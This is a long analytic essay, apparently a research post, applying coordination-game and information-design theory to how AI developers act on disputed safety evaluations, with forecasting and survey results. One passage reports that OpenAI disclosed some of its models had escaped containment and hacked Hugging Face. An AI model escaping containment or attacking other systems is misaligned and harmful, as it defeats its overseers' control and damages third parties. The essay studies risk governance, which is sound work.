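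Large groups have even more trouble agreeing. Suppose a fixed amount of evidence, with as much weight as one person's starting estimate, is divided among 100 people with independent starting views. Each person's announced estimate is then 99 per cent starting view and 1 per cent evidence. By Sethi and Yildiz's formula, about 97 per cent of the gap between any two people's starting estimates remains on average, compared with 50 per cent if everyone could see where the others had started. A poll of 100 experts may therefore reveal mostly what they thought before they saw any evidence.

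Publishing the evidence itself avoids this problem. An evaluator could also state what it expects before it runs a test, so that readers can tell how much the result changed its view.

### Judging evaluators by what they conclude

The readers discussed so far use the evidence correctly. *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* (Hsiaw and Cheng, 2016) considers people who make one mistake, called pre-screening. They use an expert's report to update their view of the expert's credibility, then use that updated view to decide how much weight to give the same report, so they count the report twice.

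Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The reader also thinks each of two evaluators is equally likely to be good or useless. A good evaluator warns of danger for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones, while a useless one warns for 50 per cent of both. The first evaluator warns of danger, which raises the reader's probability of danger to 65 per cent. The second says the model is safe. A careful reader would return to 50 per cent. A pre-screener first lowers the chance that the second evaluator is good from 50 to 45 per cent, because its report contradicts what he now believes, and then uses that lower figure to discount the same report. He ends at about 52 per cent. Someone who made the same mistake but read the reports in the opposite order would end at about 48 per cent.

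The gap is small after two reports, but Hsiaw and Cheng find that different first impressions of an expert's credibility can lead to persistent disagreement about the facts, even when people share a common prior and the same information. Their model also predicts that people who disagree about the danger will disagree about which evaluators to trust, a familiar pattern in arguments about AI.

People judge experts by their opinions. In research described by UC Irvine, agreement with an expert's politics affected trust more than twice as much as credentials did. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their views on abortion as much as a medical doctor whose views they didn't know. Abortion is more partisan than AI evaluation, so the effect may be weaker for AI evaluators.

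Even readers who reason correctly can disagree more after reading the same evaluations if some know more than others. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026) finds that people with better private information are more likely to identify the real expert among competing sources. A developer with good internal tests might therefore learn a lot from two contradictory reports from which a legislator would learn nothing.

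### What can narrow the disagreement?

Shared data has already settled some disputes about AI, such as the one over Karthik Tadepalli's doubts about METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Shared tests work best if people agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The trusting reader and the doubtful one could see any number of the same warnings without coming closer to agreement.

A track record could help those two agree. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an evaluator is good and a 90 per cent chance that it is useless. She then learns that it warned about eight of ten models that turned out to be dangerous and two of ten that turned out to be safe. That record is 47 times as likely from a good evaluator, so she should now be 84 per cent sure that it is good. But 20 cases with known outcomes are hard to find. People can score forecasts of nearer events,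 though not of human extinction. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, scored a survey of AI forecasts.

Direct argument has been less successful at narrowing disagreement. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a 2022 tournament between specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The specialists put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. They debated at length, but their views converged little.

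The organisers then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Half of the 22 participants were worried about AI and half were sceptical. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. But when asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group answered 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would cause serious harm and how bad it would be. The figures are a poor guide to opinion in general, since there were few participants and they were chosen because they disagreed.

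Even if the two groups interpreted all new evidence identically, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe might move apart before they came together. Suppose both groups trust an evaluator whose warnings are four times as likely when catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, and both treat each warning as independent.

| Number of warnings | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% |
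| 2 | 1.9% | 80% |
| 4 | 24% | 98% |
| 6 | 83% | over 99% |
| 8 | 99% | over 99% |

After two warnings, the gap has grown from 20 points to 78, even though each group responded to them as it should. A wider gap after new evidence therefore doesn't prove that either side is being stubborn.

More recent forecasts of less extreme events are closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, while members of the public gave it 35 per cent. This question differed from the ones about extinction, so the results don't show that experts and superforecasters have converged since 2022. They do suggest that the two groups can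 agree on concrete harms while disagreeing about extinction.

Experts and superforecasters also both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Without a rule written in advance, the forecasters could also have disagreed about whether it counted.

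## Can people who trust different evaluators still act together?

Two developers who both believe an evaluator that reports serious danger may still carry on if each suspects that the other trusts one that reports less. Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008), in *Investor Sentiments*, worked out how much such suspicions matter by keeping the payoffs and small private errors of a global game but dropping the common prior.

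### Act if x + q exceeds 1

Their two-player game has the same payoffs as the slowdown game: θ for acting together, θ − 1 for acting alone and 0 for staying out. Each developer studies the evidence and forms an estimate *x* that is very close to θ. Each thinks its own estimate is right on average and has its own view of the errors its rival might make. A developer's rank belief *q* is the probability it assigns to its rival's estimate being higher than its own.

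Suppose both developers slow down only if their estimates are above some cutoff. A developer exactly at the cutoff expects its rival to slow down with probability *q*, since the rival does so whenever its estimate is higher. Slowing down is therefore worth *x* + *q* − 1 on average. A developer at the cutoff has to be indifferent, so the cutoff is 1 − *q*, and the rule is

act if *x* + *q* > 1.

Working inward from the extremes gives the same answer, except that the two limits now meet at 1 − *q* instead of 0.5.

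With a common prior, two developers in identical positions must both have a *q* of one half, which gives the usual cutoff of 0.5. If A thought there was a 30 per cent chance that B was more alarmed, B would have to think there was a 70 per cent chance that A was. Without a common prior, each can think there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is more alarmed. The table shows what happens when θ is 0.6.

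| *q* for both developers | *x* + *q* | What they do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.3 | slow down | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | slow down | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | carry on | 0 |

In all three rows, the developers know almost exactly how dangerous the model is, and know that slowing down together would benefit them both. In the last row, an evaluator could get them to slow down by raising their estimates of θ by a little over 0.1. Raising *q* by the same amount would work just as well.

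### Nobody has to suspect bias

*q* can be low even when each side considers its rival's judgement unbiased. Suppose A thinks its own error is negligible and that B's estimate has a 70 per cent chance of being 0.03 too low and a 30 per cent chance of being 0.07 too high. These errors average zero, so A considers B unbiased, but *q* is only 0.3. If B thinks the same about A, they both carry on at a θ of 0.6. A might think this way if it expected B to follow an evaluator who is usually slightly too reassuring and occasionally far too alarming.

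Making the errors a hundred times smaller doesn't help. B's estimate still has a 70 per cent chance of being the lower one, and *q* depends on which estimate is higher, not on how far apart they are.

If the developers do suspect bias, more accurate tests can make things worse. In the next table, each developer thinks its rival's estimates are 0.01 too low on average, and both sets of estimates have normally distributed errors.

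| Standard deviation of the errors | *q* | Slow down if *x* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | less than 0.01 | more than 0.99 |

A bias of 0.01 hardly matters for judging the danger. It also has little effect on which developer's estimate is higher when the errors are large, but it almost completely determines which is higher when they are tiny. In that case, each developer is nearly certain that its rival is less alarmed, and slows down only if the danger would justify slowing down alone.

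### From two developers to many

Izmalkov and Yildiz also studied a large group, which we can take to be the companies in the campaign for a binding limit on training. The limit passes if a share *k* of them back it, where *k* is 1 − θ. A company at the cutoff has to judge how likely it is that at least a share *k* of the others are more favourable than it is. It backs the limit if that probability is greater than the cost *c*. (In the general version, the benefit of success can also vary with θ.)

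Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the errors are small and normally distributed. With a common prior, the limit passes if θ is above 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.69 if every company thinks the others' estimates are half a standard deviation too low, and falls to 0.31 if every company thinks they are half a standard deviation too high.

The suspicion can also affect companies that don't share it. Suppose half of the companies think the others' estimates are one standard deviation too low, and the rest don't. By Izmalkov and Yildiz's formula, the critical θ is then 0.67, compared with 0.5 if no company had the suspicion and 0.84 if all of them did. As the errors shrink, both halves end up with nearly the same cutoff, because the trusting companies raise theirs knowing that the suspicious ones will hold back.

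Mathevet (2010), in *Sentiments and rationalizability*, extended this work to people who don't share a prior and may not update their beliefs correctly. He distinguishes optimism from confidence, which is roughly how closely a person thinks his own information matches the facts and other people's information. Confident people are harder to sway, which narrows the range of possible outcomes. Less confident people respond strongly to others, so a small change by confident people can cause a larger one among the rest. Mathevet suggests that the most confident investors may drive financial markets. If so, the companies surest of their reading of a disputed evaluation might influence the others most, whether or not they trusted the right evaluator.

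### Being sure of one another's rank

Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) showed that a coordination game can have a single outcome without the usual assumption of noisy signals. People have to be nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs, nearly certain that others are too, and so on. In *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025) extended this result from a limited number of players to a large crowd in which acting is worth θ − 1 plus the share of people who act.

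Their condition is that, for some small number *e*, everyone's rank belief is within *e* of one half, everyone expects at least a share 1 − *e* of the crowd to meet this condition, and so on for every further level. The only reasonable choice is then to act for anyone whose estimate of θ is above ½ + 2*e*, and to stay out for anyone whose estimate is below ½ − 2*e*. If *e* is 0.05, this determines what people do when their estimates are above 0.6 or below 0.4. If *e* is 0.2, it does so only when their estimates are above 0.9 or below 0.1.

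A split between evaluators can easily make *e* too large. Suppose 55 per cent of companies trust an alarming evaluator, the rest trust a relaxed one, and every company in the alarmed camp has a higher estimate than any in the relaxed camp. Each company thinks it is equally likely to hold any rank within its own camp. A company in the alarmed camp then expects half of its camp, or 27.5 per cent of all companies, to be more alarmed than it is. A company in the relaxed camp expects 77.5 per cent of all companies to be more alarmed than it is. The smallest *e* that covers both is 0.275, which puts the limits at 1.05 and −0.05, so the result applies only to companies that would act alone or would never act.

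Morris and Shin explained in 2007 that a single outcome depends on people's beliefs about how their estimates rank against others' not changing abruptly from one person to the next. They give the example of a student who cares only about her place in the class. A high mark may be bad news for her, because it suggests that the exam was easy and that others did even better. If everyone reasons this way, so that people with higher estimates expect to rank lower, there is still only one outcome. But someone who believes a disputed warning is likely to conclude the opposite, that he is more alarmed than most people.

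Morris and Yildiz found that after a large shared shock, people become unsure how their views rank against everyone else's, so a big enough surprise might make the camps less distinct. The AI hacking incidents of 2026 might have had a similar effect, if they left even the relaxed camp unsure what to think.

### Two camps

Suppose again that 55 per cent of companies trust the alarming evaluator and would join a response if they expected enough others to join. The other 45 per cent trust the relaxed evaluator and will not join, whatever happens. Both facts are common knowledge.

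If the response needs 60 per cent of companies to succeed, nobody joins. The 55 per cent who are alarmed may be certain of the danger, but they know they are too few. Another alarming report makes no difference if only the same companies believe it.

If the response needs 50 per cent, the alarmed camp can succeed by itself. Each member gains 1 − *c* if they all join. But if each expects the others to stay out, they all stay out to avoid losing *c*. Both outcomes are stable, even though everyone in the camp agrees about the danger and knows the camp is large enough.

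The camp also needs 50 of every 55 members to join. A member who thinks every level of participation within the camp is equally likely puts the chance of success at 9 per cent, and so joins only if *c* is below 0.09. The table applies the same calculation to other required shares.

| Required share of all companies (*k*) | Share of the alarmed camp needed | Camp acts if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|
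| 0.6 | more than all of it | never |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 55% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.64 |

If the cost is 0.3 and the response needs half of all companies, the camp's members will join on this reasoning only if the camp includes at least 71 per cent of all companies.

The camp's members must also know how large it is. Suppose it includes 75 per cent of companies, but its members all think the figure is 40. They stay out of a response that needs 50 per cent, although they could easily have succeeded. If a confidential survey reveals the true figure to half of the camp, the informed companies make up only 37.5 per cent of the total. They know the others still think the camp is too small, so they stay out as well. If the survey is public, the whole camp can act.

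A response can succeed even when evaluators disagree. Enough people must believe the warning, and they must know that there are enough of them and that the others know this too. Even then, each of them has to expect the rest to take part.

The amount of support needed depends on the response. A law may need the support of only some companies, and can then bind the rest. A voluntary slowdown may need every leading developer, in which case a single developer that trusts the relaxed evaluator is enough to prevent it. The example may understate the relaxed camp's willingness to take part, though. Some of its members might join a response that looked certain to succeed, to avoid a quarrel with regulators or their own staff.

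### When people overestimate others' alarm

Mistaken beliefs about each other can also help people coordinate. If two developers each have a *q* of 0.7, they slow down whenever θ is above 0.3. At a θ of 0.4, both slow down and gain 0.4, whereas two developers with a *q* of 0.5 would carry on and gain nothing. Each wrongly thinks the other is probably more alarmed, but correctly predicts that the other will slow down, so neither has any reason to notice the mistake. Izmalkov and Yildiz point out that participants in laboratory experiments acted at lower values than the common-prior theory predicts, as people with a high *q* would.

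Overestimating the size of a camp is riskier. Suppose the alarmed camp includes 45 per cent of companies, its members all think it includes 80 per cent, the response needs 50 per cent and *c* is 0.3. They act, fall short and each lose 0.3. The two developers' mistake did no harm because each was willing to act if the other did, but these companies were counting on others that never intended to join. After a failure like this, even companies that still believe the evaluator may be harder to recruit.

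### Doubts too remote to check

All these predictions depend on what people believe about one another's beliefs. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows how sensitive they can be. It uses two versions of the electronic mail game, in which computers confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Here, each message has a 50 per cent chance of getting lost, and the developers have the payoffs of the slowdown game.

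In one version, θ is equally likely to be −0.4 or 0.4. A learns the value of θ, and A's computer emails B only if θ is 0.4. The reasoning is the same as in Rubinstein's original game, so both developers carry on no matter how many messages get through.

The other version replaces −0.4 with 1.2. At 1.2, the danger is great enough that A would slow down even if B did not. If B receives no message, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that θ is 1.2 and A is slowing down, so B slows down too. If A knows that θ is 0.4 and has received no reply, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that B received nothing and is therefore slowing down. Slowing down is then worth at least 0.4 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.07 to A, so A slows down. Both developers likewise slow down after any number of messages.

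Suppose that θ is 0.4 and 20 messages have got through. In both versions, the developers know the value of θ, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. An interviewer who asked only about the first few levels could not tell the versions apart. But the developers always carry on in one version and always slow down in the other. The versions differ only in a remote doubt about what one developer thinks the other thinks. In one version, the doubt is that a reassuring evaluator might be right, and in the other, that a very alarming one might be.

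Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this problem is general. If a game with a finite number of possible beliefs allows several reasonable actions, a small enough change in beliefs can make any one of them the only reasonable action. The only predictions that hold under all such changes are those that were already true of every reasonable action. In the slowdown game, we can therefore predict only that developers will slow down if they know θ is above 1 and carry on if they know it is below 0. To predict confidently that they will slow down when θ is 0.6, we need a further assumption about their beliefs.

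The proof is limited because, in the second version, the developers initially gave θ = 0.4 only a 50 per cent chance. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if the developers had to be nearly certain of θ = 0.4 from the start, small doubts could still lead them to carry on, which is the risk-dominant choice at 0.4, but not to slow down. They reply that in many real situations there is no earlier stage at which everyone agrees on the chances. That seems true of the argument about AI.

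Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the result requires dropping essentially all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often too demanding a test. Chen, Takahashi and Xiong (2022), in *Robust refinement of rationalizability with arbitrary payoff uncertainty*, find the exact condition under which the criticism of global games holds. If it were common knowledge among AI developers that none of them would ever slow down alone, the second version could not start, because it needs the possibility that θ is 1.2. Remote doubts could then prevent a slowdown but never guarantee one. Anthropic's unilateral decision to delay a training run suggests that a developer can slow down alone, at least for six weeks.

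Forecasters can still make conditional predictions, for example that developers will slow down at 0.6 if their *q* is about one half and they are all fairly sure of that. Izmalkov and Yildiz point out that a simple question is enough to find out someone's *q*. For example, a researcher could ask each developer how likely its main rival is to be more worried than the developer itself.

### What people in AI think others believe

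Surveys about AI seldom ask people to guess what others think, but Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) describe one that did in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. It covered about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The researchers expected their colleagues to see work on alignment and work on making AI more capable as mutually exclusive, but most didn't. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* also found that people had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. Alignment researchers belong to a small field and read one another's work, so rival companies may well misjudge each other more.

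Surveys of AI experts give conflicting impressions of how many are worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 111 experts fell into two camps, but 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of them saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9 per cent saw more risks. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most, though more mentioned the control of future systems.

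These results are compatible, since a researcher can think catastrophe deserves concern without naming it as their main worry. But a developer that had read only the first survey might think nearly everyone was worried, and one that had read only the second might think almost no one was. Both surveys predate the models and incidents of 2026.

People who work in AI have had reasons to hide their concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. A marketing agency ran the survey, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

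*‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times, provides better evidence. It is based partly on interviews with a dozen employees of AI companies. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. An Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that they had all been saying this, and added, "It's just public-facing now." Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then posted their own warnings. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist.

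Anthropic's employees seem to have known about one another's concerns already. They learned less from Coxon's resignation than did the public and people at other companies, who could not read the chat. The resignation was probably not the only cause of what followed, because many employees had become more worried in July, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The people posting were staff, who can pressure executives but don't decide whether a company slows down.

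Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold a view but think most others don't. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reviews the research on it, including a study in which American students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with drinking. In some other studies, people quickly changed their behaviour once they learned what others thought. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public*, a survey of 467 farmers and 1,200 other people in Ireland, found that every group underestimated how worried the public was about climate change and how willing it was to act.

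The American public may be making the same mistake about AI. In an October 2026 poll covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. The figures are for people's own views, so they don't show whether the 64 per cent knew they were a majority.

A public list of signatures shows the minimum size of a camp, because it leaves out people who agree but stay silent. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) covered it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it later reached 1,386. Some of the later signatories may have joined because they saw how many had already signed, although others may just have heard about it late. By contrast, the most alarmed employees were the most likely to post after Coxon's resignation, so a rival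 company that judged the whole industry by their posts would have overestimated how many people it could count on.

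## Should evaluators publish one verdict or several?

Evaluators could settle their differences in private and publish one verdict, much as a central bank announces one interest rate even when its committee members disagree. A developer that doesn't know which evaluator its rivals trust could then predict them more easily. But everyone would rely on the same verdict, so if it were wrong, they would all make the same mistake.

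### The danger of a single loud voice

In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin model how people respond to a public signal when they choose from a continuous scale instead of either acting or staying out. Suppose each developer decides how many months to delay its next model, and θ is the delay that the danger justifies. Each developer wants its delay to be close to θ. It also wants to match the others, since it loses customers if it waits longer than they do and attracts blame if it waits less. It puts weight *w* on matching the others and 1 − *w* on being close to θ.

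Each developer reads an evaluator's report, which has precision α, and runs its own tests, which have precision β. If it cared only about θ, it would give the report a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium it gives the report a weight of

α / (α + β(1 − *w*)).

If the report and the tests are equally precise and *w* is 0.5, developers in equilibrium give the report a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Suppose θ is 6 months, the developers' own results average 6 and the report's estimate is 9. The average delay would be 7.5 months with a weight of 1/2, but it is 8 in equilibrium, so the report's error moves the average a third further from θ.

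The developers are acting reasonably. A developer whose own result is 6 estimates θ at 7.5. It knows the others have also read the 9, so it expects their estimates to average 8.25, and it expects them to predict an average of about 8.6. Each further step of reasoning about what others expect moves the predicted average closer to 9.

Morris and Shin add that people who rely more on a public signal have less reason to acquire private information. Developers might do less of their own testing because everyone would follow the evaluator anyway. Statistical agencies have had a related worry about publishing noisy figures too often. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were unsettling financial markets.

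### How bad does the report have to be?

In Morris and Shin's model, developers that guess the others' choices well gain what those that guess badly lose. These gains and losses cancel out, so the result for the group as a whole depends only on how far the developers' choices are from θ. The table gives the average squared error in the developers' delays when *w* is 0.75 and their own tests have a precision of 1.

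| Precision of the report | Weight developers give it | Average squared error | Error if they ignored one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| no report | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/4 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A very rough report leaves the developers worse off than silence would, although it contains real information. Svensson (2006), in a comment on *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that this result was nearly an argument for openness by central banks, although many readers had taken it as an argument against. Making a public signal more precise does harm only when α/β is below (2*w* − 1)(1 − *w*), which is never more than one eighth. If *w* is one half or less, extra precision never does harm. Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank, with all its staff and data, would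 be that much worse informed than a private investor.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted this in a reply published alongside Svensson's comment, but pointed out that the standard is higher when the choice is between publishing and saying nothing. A report then does good only if α/β exceeds 2*w* − 1. This threshold is 0.5 when *w* is 0.75 and 0.8 when *w* is 0.9. Svensson had derived the same formula, but doubted that anyone ever faces this choice, because some public information is always available already.

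The one-eighth limit is reassuring for AI evaluators, but the one-half limit is less so. An evaluator falls below one half if its typical error is more than about 1.4 times the developers' own. Outsiders with a few weeks' access to a model could easily be that much less accurate than the company that built it. Rival developers know much less about the model, though, so an outside report may still be the most precise evidence they have.

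Morris and colleagues also considered public and private signals that share an error. In their example, two people each have a private signal with an error variance of 0.5, half of which comes from a mistake they both make, and *w* is 0.5. Without a public signal, the average squared error in their actions is 0.5. A public signal with a variance of 1 and a fully independent error reduces it to 0.35. A public signal with half that variance reduces it only to 0.39 if it repeats part of the shared mistake. An evaluator that runs its own rough tests can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that relies on the developers' data. Svensson objected that the public body's signal in this example contains an unusually large amount of the shared mistake. If it contains only as much as everyone else's, publishing the body's best estimate reduces the error to 0.20.

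### Is matching worth anything in itself?

All these results assume that matching others has no value for the group. Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, showed that conclusions about public signals depend heavily on this assumption. A public signal makes people's mistakes more alike and their actions less scattered. Whether this helps the group depends on how much it loses from scattered actions compared with shared mistakes.

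The report with a precision of 1/8 raised the average squared error from 1 to 1.33. But if developers really are better off when their delays are close together, and this counts for three quarters of the group's loss, as it does for each developer, then publishing the report lowers the total loss from 1 to 0.67. Developers give the report the same weight as before, but that weight now minimizes the group's loss.

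AI developers probably do gain from matching one another's choices, so Morris and Shin's warning applies better to investors guessing one another's trades than to developers considering a joint slowdown. The warning still partly applies to developers, because they gain less from matching if they all delay by the wrong amount. Angeletos and Pavan also found that better information of any kind can do harm when people would choose badly even if they knew θ exactly, as developers in a prisoner's dilemma would.

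A government that can act on its own findings has less need to publish them. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger when the announcer also intervenes directly. A government AI institute might be in this position if its ministers could restrict a dangerous model themselves, but an independent evaluator can only publish reports.

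### Who should hear it?

Evaluators could agree on a simple pass or fail, publish a verdict with the dissenting opinions attached, issue separate reports, or give a report to only part of the audience.

Cornand and Heinemann (2008) found in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* that a public body should always make its information as precise as it can, but should sometimes limit who receives it. When it limits the audience, people who receive the report know that others haven't seen it, so they rely on it less. In the weight formula, *w* is multiplied by the share of people who receive the report.

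The next table compares several ways of publishing, with *w* at 0.75 and the developers' own precision at 1. The assumptions are that the evaluators' errors are independent and, as before, that only the distance from θ counts.

| Design | Average squared error, rough reports (α = 1/8) | Average squared error, accurate reports (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One report, to everyone | 1.33 | 0.68 |
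| One report, to half the developers | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Two reports, both to everyone | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| Two reports, each to a different half | 0.92 | 0.53 |

Sending each report to a separate audience helps when the reports are rough, but when they are accurate, it is better for everyone to read both. Several evaluators are better than one in either case, because two reports always do better than one sent to the same number of people.

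Splitting the audience is a serious problem when a response needs most of the industry, because too few companies may have seen the warning for the response to succeed. The news can also leak. Hüning and Meub (2016), in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, model a second period in which people who missed the announcement learn about it from the media or by watching others. Those who heard it first expect this and rely on the announcement even more, so the public body should tell fewer people to begin with. A confidential warning to half the AI companies would probably reach the rest within days, and the evaluator would have to explain why it chose that half.

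Myatt and Wallace suggest that a public body limit how clearly it speaks, rather than whom it speaks to. In their model of an economy, it is always best for the body to say something, but not with perfect clarity. They quote Alan Greenspan, who said that as a central banker he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence". An AI evaluator that was deliberately vague would invite suspicion that it was protecting a developer.

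### Sounding the alarm without giving the details

An evaluator who publishes only a pass-or-fail verdict deliberately withholds information. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, explain why this can help people act together. Their main example is a stress test, in which a regulator announces whether a bank is sound in order to persuade investors to stay. The regulator commits to a rule for its announcements before it learns the bank's condition. It also plans for the worst case, in which investors leave whenever staying and leaving are both reasonable.

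The campaign for a limit on training works the same way. The limit passes if at least a share 1 − θ of companies back it, so it fails even if all of them back it when θ is below 0, and passes even if none do when θ is above 1. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2, companies have no private information and the cost *c* is 0.55. A company then backs the limit only if it thinks the chance of success is above 55 per cent.

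| What the evaluator does | What a company can count on | Limit is sure to pass if θ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | a 33% chance that θ is above 1 | 1 |
| Publishes θ exactly | success only if θ is above 1 | 1 |
| Sounds an alarm whenever θ is above 0.2 | a 56% chance that θ is above 1 | 0.2 |

After the alarm, each company would back the limit even if it expected no others to. They therefore all back it, and it passes. The alarm works because it groups middling cases with extreme ones. A company that learned θ was exactly 0.3 would know that success depended on the others, and would again have to guess what they would do.

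Companies' private information complicates this, but Inostroza and Pavan found that the best rule still gets them all to take the same action. Some companies act because their own evidence is strong enough, and the rest act because they can work out that those companies will. Each company can predict what the others will do without knowing exactly why. In the banking case, a good stress test leaves no doubt about how investors will respond, even though they may still disagree about how healthy the bank is. By the same reasoning, AI evaluators would need to remove doubt about what developers will do, even if people still disagree about how dangerous a model is.

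A simple alarm is the best rule when the announcement can't change which companies are more inclined to act. Normally distributed errors meet this condition. Otherwise a more detailed verdict can do better. In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, θ again ranges from −1 to 2 and each person has a high or a low private signal. If the cost is 0.52, an alarm for every θ above 0 leaves everyone 50 per cent sure that θ is above 1, so they may all stay out. The announcer can get everyone to act by also saying whether θ is close to 1. If it isn't, people with a high signal think there is a 53 per cent chance that θ is above 1, which is just enough for them to act whatever the others do. People with a low signal know this, so they think success is at least 73 per cent likely and act too. If θ is close to 1, people with a low signal are more confident than those with a high signal, and the roles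 are reversed.

### Could an evaluator keep to the rule?

Suppose an evaluator has promised to sound the alarm only when θ is above 0.2, and it finds that θ is 0.15. The limit could pass if 85 per cent of companies backed it, and an alarm would get all of them to do so. An evaluator that wants the limit will be tempted to break its promise. But if companies expect an alarm whenever θ is above 0, they will be only 50 per cent sure after an alarm that θ is above 1. They need to be 55 per cent sure, so they may ignore the alarm even when θ is 0.9.

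An evaluator could commit itself to a rule by publishing the test, the pass mark and the scoring method in advance, and letting someone else run the test. A reputation also helps, though an evaluator might be willing to sacrifice it for one extremely important decision. Some of Inostroza and Pavan's rules would be hard to promise at all, because no evaluator could defend them in public after an accident. For example, if the announcer cares only about how often the response succeeds, its best rule may be to sound the alarm for some weaker cases and stay silent for some stronger ones, because this makes it harder for people to work out θ.

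The rule also requires everyone to agree beforehand on how likely each θ is. A company that thought values above 1 very unlikely would hear the same alarm and stay out. The evaluator must also control what the public learns. If a second evaluator responds to the alarm by publishing its own estimate of θ as 0.3, companies know they are in the middle range and can no longer count on one another. This makes a single alarm of this kind hard to combine with a tradition of publishing evidence. Finally, Inostroza and Pavan's announcer always wants the response to succeed, which fits a campaigner better than a neutral evaluator.

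### Warnings from a rival

Developers often know most about the dangers of their own models, so they are well placed to give the first warning, but they also gain if their rivals slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines two competing labs, each with its own private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In one result, both labs set their risk thresholds for acting too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, where hysteresis means that something stays in its old state after conditions have changed.

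A rival also has reason to doubt the warning. Suppose lab B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new type of model is dangerous, and that lab A would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models. If B thinks A would also warn about 10 per cent of safe models, a warning raises B's estimate to 79 per cent. But if B thinks A would warn about 60 per cent of safe models to slow B down, the same warning raises the estimate only to 39 per cent, even if A is sincere.

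A might try to strengthen its case by showing only its most alarming evidence. In the 2026 model, such selective disclosure can undermine trust in everything the labs share. For example, suppose A runs ten tests, each of which gives an alarming result for half of dangerous models and a fifth of safe ones, and shows B three alarming results.

| What B believes about the three results | B's probability of danger |
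|---|---|
| They are the only tests A ran | 87% |
| A ran ten tests and shows three alarming results whenever it has them | 56% |
| A ran ten tests and the other seven were reassuring | 20% |

If eight of the ten tests had been alarming, showing all ten would have made B more than 99 per cent sure of danger. By showing only the three most alarming results, A loses most of the value of its evidence, because B can't tell whether the other seven include five alarming results or none.

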